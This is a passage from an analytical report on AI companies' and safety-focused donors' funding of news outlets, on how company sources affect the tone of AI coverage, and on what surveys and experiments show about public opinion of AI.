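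Some publishers have both accepted funding from AI companies and sued them. In 2024 the *Seattle Times* and *Newsday* were among the first papers in the Lenfest programme, which OpenAI and Microsoft then funded. Each newsroom was to receive $500,000 for an AI specialist, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Both papers later sued the two companies. In the complaint, quoted in *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI*, they call chatbots "rapacious consumers" of articles that people wrote. The grants evidently did not keep the publishers from suing, but the lawsuits may not reflect the papers' coverage, because lawyers and reporters work for different parts of a newspaper.

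### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to compare coverage of an AI company in newspapers it pays, newspapers suing it and newspapers with neither tie. Individual examples point away from crude influence. Axios takes OpenAI's money, but told its readers that OpenAI bought TBPN as part of an effort to shape public conversation. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* was in the Lenfest programme and reported on the political spending of groups that OpenAI's backers support. Neither case can show what the outlet would have written without the money, or which stories it decided against.

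A proper test could borrow from the recall study. Researchers would list bad news about OpenAI that any newspaper could report, such as a fine, a court defeat or a safety failure, and record which papers covered each event. They would do the same for AI companies that have no contract with those papers. If a newspaper covered less of the bad news about OpenAI after signing a contract with it, but just as much of the bad news about the other companies, the contract would be the likely explanation.

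Suppose that 20 newspapers reported 60% of the bad news about OpenAI before they signed and 50% afterwards, while they reported 60% of the bad news about other companies throughout. To have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point drop by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 760 opportunities to report, or 38 events per newspaper, in each of four groups (OpenAI and the other companies, before and after signing). They would actually need more, because newspapers tend to cover the same events. A study of one or two newspapers could therefore easily miss an effect as large as the one at *Money*.

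To test whether licensing deals change coverage, it is safer to compare each newspaper with its own past than to compare newspapers with and without contracts. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to the Reuters Institute, so the second comparison would also be between large newspapers and small ones. Some earlier coverage has already been coded. Zai and colleagues' sample from 2020 to 2022, before News Corp's deal with OpenAI, includes the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and the *Sun*. But they coded coverage of AI in general, and a contract with OpenAI is more likely to affect stories about OpenAI.

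Publishers with neither a contract nor a lawsuit aren't neutral, since many hope to sign a contract. Papers like the *Seattle Times* need a category of their own. The count would have to exclude stories about copyright, because every publisher has an interest in those. Testing the effect of advertising would also require figures for what each AI company spends at each outlet. Reuter and Zitzewitz had to buy comparable figures from a firm that tracks advertisements.

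### Philanthropy on the other side

Charities that worry about AI also pay for coverage. The largest recent example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit founded in 2022. Its *Fellowship* describes a program in which journalists train for three months and then work for nine months in a newsroom that covers AI. Tarbell pays them $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, *The Verge* and NBC News.

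Manifund's entry on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in a database of AI safety grants lists about $26 million in grants, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. That foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%. Moskovitz and Tallinn are two of the three donors Weiss-Blatt blames for the AI panic.

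In October 2026 Tarbell moved from paying individuals to paying institutions. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. In the previous four years, it had committed only about $400,000 in grants. The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at NPR, the American public radio network, and another $250,000 went to NPR's reporting on politics, money and power, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. One of the podcast's two hosts is Kevin Roose, who had the conversation with Microsoft's chatbot.

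OpenAI objected to this funding in the autumn of 2025, after NBC News reported that the company was sending legal threats to non-profit groups that criticised it. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell was paying the reporter, and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC added a disclosure to the article. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself.

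The institute's recorded gifts to Tarbell come to $150,000, less than 1% of the total in Manifund's database, though that total includes money from 2026. Readers should still know about a small gift from a group that appears in the story, and OpenAI was right to ask for the disclosure. But the connection is weak evidence of whether the article was accurate.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in the 2025 fellows' articles, and that only a handful were about AI's benefits. However, it gives no percentages and does not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same desks. The subjects it treats as suspicious include deepfakes, cheating, prejudiced models and the energy use of data centres, which reporters all over the world also cover without grants.

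The *Examiner* makes a better point about resources. NBC announced large layoffs a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. A donor who never sees an article before publication can still change the news by making one kind of reporter cheaper than the rest. This is another form of information subsidy, in which the donor provides a salary instead of a press release. Tarbell's institutional grants are more directed than its fellowships. Their priorities include reporting on the leading AI companies and on how they and their political allies influence American politics, so an editor who wants the money has a reason to propose that kind of story.

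Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that fellows and newsrooms have full control, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporters instead of answering their findings. Coefficient Giving said it has no part in coverage decisions. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with his co-host's newsletter. All three have an interest in the arrangement, but Tani, who has doubts about it, also credits the fellows with real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tani still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

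Neither camp is independent of the industry. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Tani describes his foundation as having ties to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The sums are similar. OpenAI's two grants to the American Journalism Project and its 2026 grant to Lenfest total $15 million in cash and $13 million in credits. But OpenAI's money mostly pays for tools and the people who build them, while Tarbell's pays for stories about AI. If either kind of money changes what readers learn about AI companies, Tarbell's would do so more directly.

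Some funders distrust both camps. The Pulitzer Center, an American charity that supports reporting, gives journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate the effects of AI. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. The center also wants the reporting it funds to have an effect, since its fellows must write a plan for the impact of their work.

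### Firewalls and disclosure

News organisations have two usual defences against pressure from the people who pay them. One is editorial separation, or a firewall, which keeps those people out of news decisions. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* uses the standard wording of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of non-profit newsrooms. Under that policy, the newsroom keeps full authority over its content, makes news judgments without regard to donors and gives them no right to review an article. Tarbell describes two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms.

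The other defence is disclosure, which means telling readers about the payment. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to mention its support, but does not require them to. NBC's disclosure appeared only after OpenAI complained. Scientists' declarations can also be incomplete, and many company links in social media research went undeclared.

The Axios article about OpenAI's grant to local news ends with a good disclosure. It states that OpenAI has a licence to part of Axios' archives, helps to pay for Axios' expansion into new cities and supplies it with AI tools, and that Axios has editorial independence. The article also mentions the lawsuits against OpenAI, but it quotes only an OpenAI executive and the head of the charity that received the grant. Many short business stories are sourced this narrowly, so a reader who knows about OpenAI's funding still can't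 tell whether it affected the article.

There is little direct evidence that either defence works. Reuter and Zitzewitz mention a 1996 *Kiplinger's* article in which editors at several personal finance magazines, including the three in the study, said that advertisers had no influence over what they published. The editors may have believed this, since the favouritism could have been unconscious. A firewall would not stop an unconscious preference, which requires no instruction from the business side. The lack of measured favouritism at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* could mean that their firewalls were better or that they depended less on fund companies' advertising.

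Tarbell could let independent researchers test its firewall. It selects fellows after a work test and two rounds of interviews, so some applicants narrowly miss a place every year. If Tarbell shared the names in confidence, researchers could compare the articles that fellows and near-miss applicants wrote about AI before and after the selection. The two groups should be similar in talent and interests, so a difference that appeared only afterwards would probably come from the fellowship. The training or the newsroom might have caused it rather than the donors, so researchers would also have to compare fellows with colleagues on the same desk.

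## Whether company sources change an article's tone and readers' views

People who worry about company sources usually assume that quoting company people makes an article more favourable, and that its readers then think better of AI. The evidence on tone is fairly strong, although it can't show how much of the effect the sources cause. The evidence on readers is much weaker. Americans were already more worried than excited about AI while most coverage was still positive.

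### 208 articles from three American dailies

Vicsek and colleagues studied sources and tone together in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. They selected articles that a news database listed mainly under AI and that discussed it in the headline or first paragraph. The sample had 208 articles, with 100 from the *Journal*, 60 from the *Times* and 48 from the *Post*. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, and their agreement generally exceeded 0.80, the stricter of the two usual standards.

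The coders recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs. Benefits got more weight in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, and the rest had no clear leaning. Benefits got more weight in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, 38% of the *Times*'s and 29% of the *Post*'s.

Most of the drawbacks reported were practical. Just over half of the articles mentioned something AI did badly, and about a quarter raised questions about power and regulation. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

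The team also looked for hype (grandiose expectations) and disappointment (complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises). Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. Hype was usually limited to a sentence or two from someone in the industry with a stake in the product, while disappointment could fill a whole article, such as the *Times*'s account of how IBM had given up its grand plans for Watson, its best-known AI system. The *Journal* was the most favourable of the three newspapers but hyped AI no more than the others, and some of its articles were about the hype itself.

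This is good evidence that leading American newspapers did not simply pass on the industry's excitement, at least in a year when AI received less attention than before or since. But sceptical coverage isn't necessarily accurate. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the study period ended, and AI has since improved far more than the disappointed articles would have led readers to expect. Articles that cited only people with a stake in the product were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that cited only people without one. The people with a stake had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the optimists were closer to the truth about what the technology would be able to do.

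### Articles that cite only invested sources

Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers as invested sources if they are building the system under discussion, since they may need funding for it or be attached to their own work.

| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | No clear leaning | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
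| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 17% | 71% |

The gap between 71% and 12% is large, but the comparison is mostly between different kinds of story. A report on a new voice assistant has a maker to quote, and it would probably focus on what the assistant can do no matter who was quoted. An article about facial-recognition law may not feature a product, so nobody in it could count as invested. Some of the 41 articles cite nobody, and the sample also contains opinion pieces written to criticise, including one in which the former Google researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged the media not to fall for "the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems".

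Comparing the 52 articles with the 115 is fairer, because all of them cite someone with a stake. The share that stressed benefits was 25 percentage points lower among articles that also cited other people. With samples of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But articles with no clear leaning account for more than half of the difference. The share that stressed costs was only 11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Articles with additional sources were more balanced, but not clearly more critical.

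Even this fairer comparison can't show that the additional sources changed the tone. Reporters probably look for a second opinion when they already doubt a claim, and that doubt would explain both the outside source and the less favourable article. Part of the link also comes from how articles are coded. If a chief executive says that a product saves doctors an hour a day, coders will record a benefit, and the article may count as favourable even if the reporter's own sentences are all neutral.

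The *Journal*'s large share of the sample is a smaller problem. If it had published two thirds of the articles with only invested sources and 45% of those with a mixture, the newspapers' overall leanings would produce a gap of about five points, not 25. Even if all 52 articles had come from the *Journal* and none of the 41 had, those leanings would explain only about 24 of the 59 points between the 52 and the 41.

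Reporters' own habits seem to affect tone a good deal. Of the 52 articles that cited only invested sources, 11 still stressed costs, and a close reading showed that the reporters had supplied the criticism themselves. At the *Times*, 38% of such articles stressed costs, not far below the 43% for all of its AI articles. At the *Journal*, the figure was 7%, compared with 27% overall. These percentages are based on very few articles, but they suggest that a one-sided list of sources makes much less difference at a newspaper whose reporters are willing to challenge those sources.

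The pattern is much weaker when people are sorted by employer than when they are sorted by stake. Benefits dominated in 51% of the 155 articles that cited someone from a business and in 43% of the 134 that cited an expert from outside business. At least 81 articles cited both, which blurs the comparison. Vicsek and colleagues also point out that the outside experts were often describing systems they were developing, which supports the suspicion that professors may add little balance to stories about their own inventions.

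The most critical articles cited types of people who rarely appear in the coverage. Drawbacks dominated in 56% of the 32 articles with a former company employee, 63% of the 35 with a politician or official, and seven of the eight with an activist. In the four-country newspaper sample, however, politicians were among the most enthusiastic speakers. Perhaps American reporters called politicians mainly when something had gone wrong, while European politicians were promoting national plans for AI.

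### Why one outside voice may matter more than the source share

Most of the argument about industry dominance concerns companies' share of all the people quoted, but a reader sees one article at a time. Suppose two newspapers each publish ten articles about AI that together quote 20 people, half of whom have a stake in a product. At one newspaper, every article quotes one person with a stake and one without. At the other, five articles quote two people with a stake, and the other five quote two people without one.

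The invested share is 50% at both newspapers. If the percentages in the table applied, 46% of articles at the first newspaper and about 42% at the second would stress benefits, so the average tone would hardly differ either. But half of the second newspaper's articles would include nobody in a position to dispute the claims, and those would probably be the articles about new products.

The first quotation from an outsider probably has more effect than the third or fourth, because it shows readers that the claim is open to dispute. It also helps reporters who are reluctant to criticise a product in their own voice. If so, outside quotations would make more difference at newspapers like the *Journal* than at the *Times*, where reporters more often raised the problems themselves.

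Some kinds of news rarely quote outside experts. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* examined the 668 British news stories that Sumner and colleagues had studied, along with 185 Dutch ones. Only 7.5% of the British stories and 7% of the Dutch ones quoted an expert whom the press release had not already quoted. That is about 63 stories, too few to answer precisely the study's main question of whether stories with an independent expert exaggerate less.

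The three American dailies did much better. Of their 167 articles with an invested source, 115 also cited someone else. Few outlets have their resources. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, five of Brazil's main technology sites each published an average of 50 articles a day, which leaves little time to contact a second source.

A simple test would be to collect many newspapers' reports of the same product launches and compare those that quoted an outsider with those that didn't. Coders would rate the tone of only the reporter's own sentences, so that the quotations alone could not produce a difference. Comparing articles within each newspaper across several launches would also control for differences in the newspapers' general outlook. But reporters choose when to call an outsider, and they may do so when they already have doubts.

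A newsroom could settle that with a randomized experiment. For half of its launch stories, chosen at random, the reporter would have to call a specialist with no stake in the product and print the specialist's opinion, whether good or bad. Detecting an effect as large as the 25-point gap would take about 60 stories in each group, and detecting one half that size would take about 230. Readers could then answer questions about AI after seeing a story from one group or the other, which would test both halves of the critics' argument. Adding versions with a second outside specialist would show whether the first makes the most difference.

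### Whether opinion follows coverage

The public was not content with AI in the years before ChatGPT, although coverage was favourable, which counts against the idea that favourable coverage makes people favourable. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for all adults, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks them down by age.

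| Year | All adults: more excited | All adults: more concerned | Under 30: more concerned | Aged 50–64: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew's November 2021 survey fell within the period that Vicsek and colleagues studied. The three leading newspapers in their study were then publishing somewhat more articles that stressed AI's benefits than its drawbacks, while twice as many Americans were concerned as excited. Job losses were among the main reasons for concern, but they appeared in only five of the 208 articles. The public evidently didn't get its worries from these newspapers. They may have come from television, films, earlier coverage or people's own experience of work.

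Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Ryazanov and his co-authors found that coverage grew rapidly and became more negative in the same months, so the news may have made the public more concerned. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT then, and some had good reason to worry about their jobs regardless of what they read in the news. A change of wording can't explain the rise, because Pew's only change to the question came after 2021 and before the December 2022 survey.

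National coverage alone explains the figures since then less well. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Unless the two groups follow very different news, something else must be affecting at least one of them.

Pew's result holds when the question is asked differently. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited participants, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. This is strong evidence that companies have not won over the American public through the news, although opinion might have been even worse without their efforts.

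Comparisons between countries give the idea a little more support. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. One comparison they cite put support for AI at 84.5% in India and 43.4% in France. Piper and Pearman found that Indian news is also less cautionary than North American news. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that people in many of 24 other countries are less concerned about AI than Americans are. But readers' views could instead shape the coverage, since reporters share their readers' culture and editors know what their readers think. Biały and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how much people trust their institutions.

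Britain does not fit well with the idea that industry-led coverage makes the public more favourable to AI. It is where researchers first argued that industry led the coverage, yet its public is among the more sceptical. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the Reuters Institute, draws on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. According to NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025), respondents in Japan and Argentina were generally more optimistic about AI's effects on society than those in Britain and the United States.

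People's media habits predict some of their views of AI. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found more support among those who followed technology news. Enthusiasts are also more likely to follow technology news in the first place, so the survey is weak evidence that the news changes people's views. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that people's media habits and politics predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. Their data run from 2023 to 2025, and the subject may have become more partisan since. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very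 serious in September 2026.

### What experiments show about single articles

Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effect of the news from everything else that happens in a year, because researchers decide at random who reads what. Only 12.4% of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed (roughly 31) used survey experiments.

Reading a single sentence about AI's promise or danger has little effect on support for it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI in March 2020. Some then read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both claims and some neither. On a scale of support from 0 to 4, people who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read only the frightening one averaged 2.41. This was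 the only statistically significant difference between groups. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50 and those who read both averaged 2.55. These averages are consistent with opposing messages cancelling out, but the differences were too small to show that they do.

Pictures changed opinion only when combined with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with images of villainous machines from films.

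Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed 1,150 people in Germany a short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. Half read a positive version and half a negative one, and the version they read affected how risky, useful and valuable they thought the robots were.

The negative version also changed how people weighed benefits against risks. After a positive article, people counted benefits towards their overall judgement regardless of the risks they saw. After a negative one, people who saw high risks gave benefits only about half as much weight as people who saw average risks. If this applies to AI in general, news of its benefits does less to improve worried readers' opinions after alarming coverage. However, factory robots are a narrow subject, and readers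 may have firmer views about chatbots they use every day.

The content of a text seems to influence readers' views more than its vocabulary does. Critics often complain that reporters make AI sound human by writing that it "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such words on 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation with or without them. The wording made little or no difference to their views on most questions.

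Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophic risks and came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, Hou and colleagues found that the data fit a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. The articles did not change people's expectations about AI replacing workers, and the results on whether humans could lose control of AI were inconclusive. The effect of an ordinary article is probably smaller, because these participants had to pass a reading test and there was no comparison group that read something unrelated.

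In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger found that 862 Germans who read a news-style article trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress instead of risk, though the effects were modest. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta studied policy views, which companies care about more directly, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). Among 2,142 Americans, a positive account of AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

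An article's tone can therefore shift readers' views, at least for a few minutes. Outside an experiment, readers soon meet the opposite message, and these studies don't establish how long the change lasts. The studies also vary the message but not the speaker. A test of company influence would attribute the same claim to a chief executive for some readers, an independent scientist for others and nobody for the rest. Readers who distrust companies might discount the executive, which would make a claim from a company source less persuasive than the same claim in the reporter's own voice.

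### What people think about

Companies could still strongly influence which subjects get covered, even if they have lost the argument over whether AI is good. Nearly everyone in the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed has now heard of AI, and 34% of people used a generative AI system weekly in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The products, their launches and the resulting coverage have presumably all contributed.

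The public's priorities differ from those in company press releases, however. Eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. According to the poll's commentary, Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Critics feared that business coverage would make readers forget about public oversight, but on this evidence it hasn't.

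But companies may have contributed to some of these fears. As industry leaders moved from warning about extinction to warning about jobs, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. If the warnings contributed to this rise, companies would have influenced what people think about while worsening their opinion of the product. Layoffs and the difficulty of finding a first job could also explain the figures.

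Nobody appears to have repeated McCombs and Shaw's Chapel Hill study for AI. Repeating it every few months would show whether news coverage or the public's priorities changed first. To find out whether companies set the agenda for both, researchers would also need to rank the subjects in company announcements.

### Politicians and investors

Companies need investors to fund them, customers to buy from them, and politicians not to regulate them too tightly, but they don't need most of the public to like AI. A few thousand well-placed readers may therefore matter more to them than millions of others. OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, whose small audience works mostly in and around technology, is consistent with this.

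Vicsek and colleagues argue that prestigious newspapers matter especially because decision-makers read them. Expectations can attract money and shape regulation before a technology has been shown to work, and a few articles in their sample noted that hype helps companies raise capital. Judging by their figures, the risk seems greatest at the *Journal*, the most business-oriented of the three newspapers. Its reporters were the least likely to add criticism when everyone they cited had a stake in the product.

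The same year of coverage also shows the limits of this influence. Disappointment was more common than hype across the three newspapers combined, and researchers who study expectations think that disappointment can reduce investment. Yet investment was continuing despite the sceptical coverage. A *Journal* headline from June 2022 read "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality". Large companies know their own research better than a newspaper does, so those most able to fund AI probably depended least on news coverage. Smaller investors, who have less information of their own, may be easier to influence.

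There is less evidence on how news coverage affects politicians. Vicsek and colleagues cite Fawzi's study of how political actors and journalists perceive the media's influence on policy, but people can misjudge what influences them. Vicsek and colleagues also note that public bodies influence the news, since reporters rely on them for leads and information. For example, German coverage of AI rose when the government published its AI strategy.

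Companies can also reach governments directly, through lobbyists, advisers and meetings. Brodeur and colleagues' result suggests that a favourable story could still help them by making voters less eager for regulation. But 86% of Americans favour independent safety standards, so public pressure is now mostly against the companies. If legislators still don't regulate them, favourable news coverage is unlikely to be the main reason.

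Researchers could repeat the framing experiments with legislators' staff and professional investors. Each participant would read a report of the same launch, with or without comment from someone outside the company, and then recommend a rule or an investment. These participants would be harder to recruit than an online panel, but the results would show more about what companies gain from the coverage.
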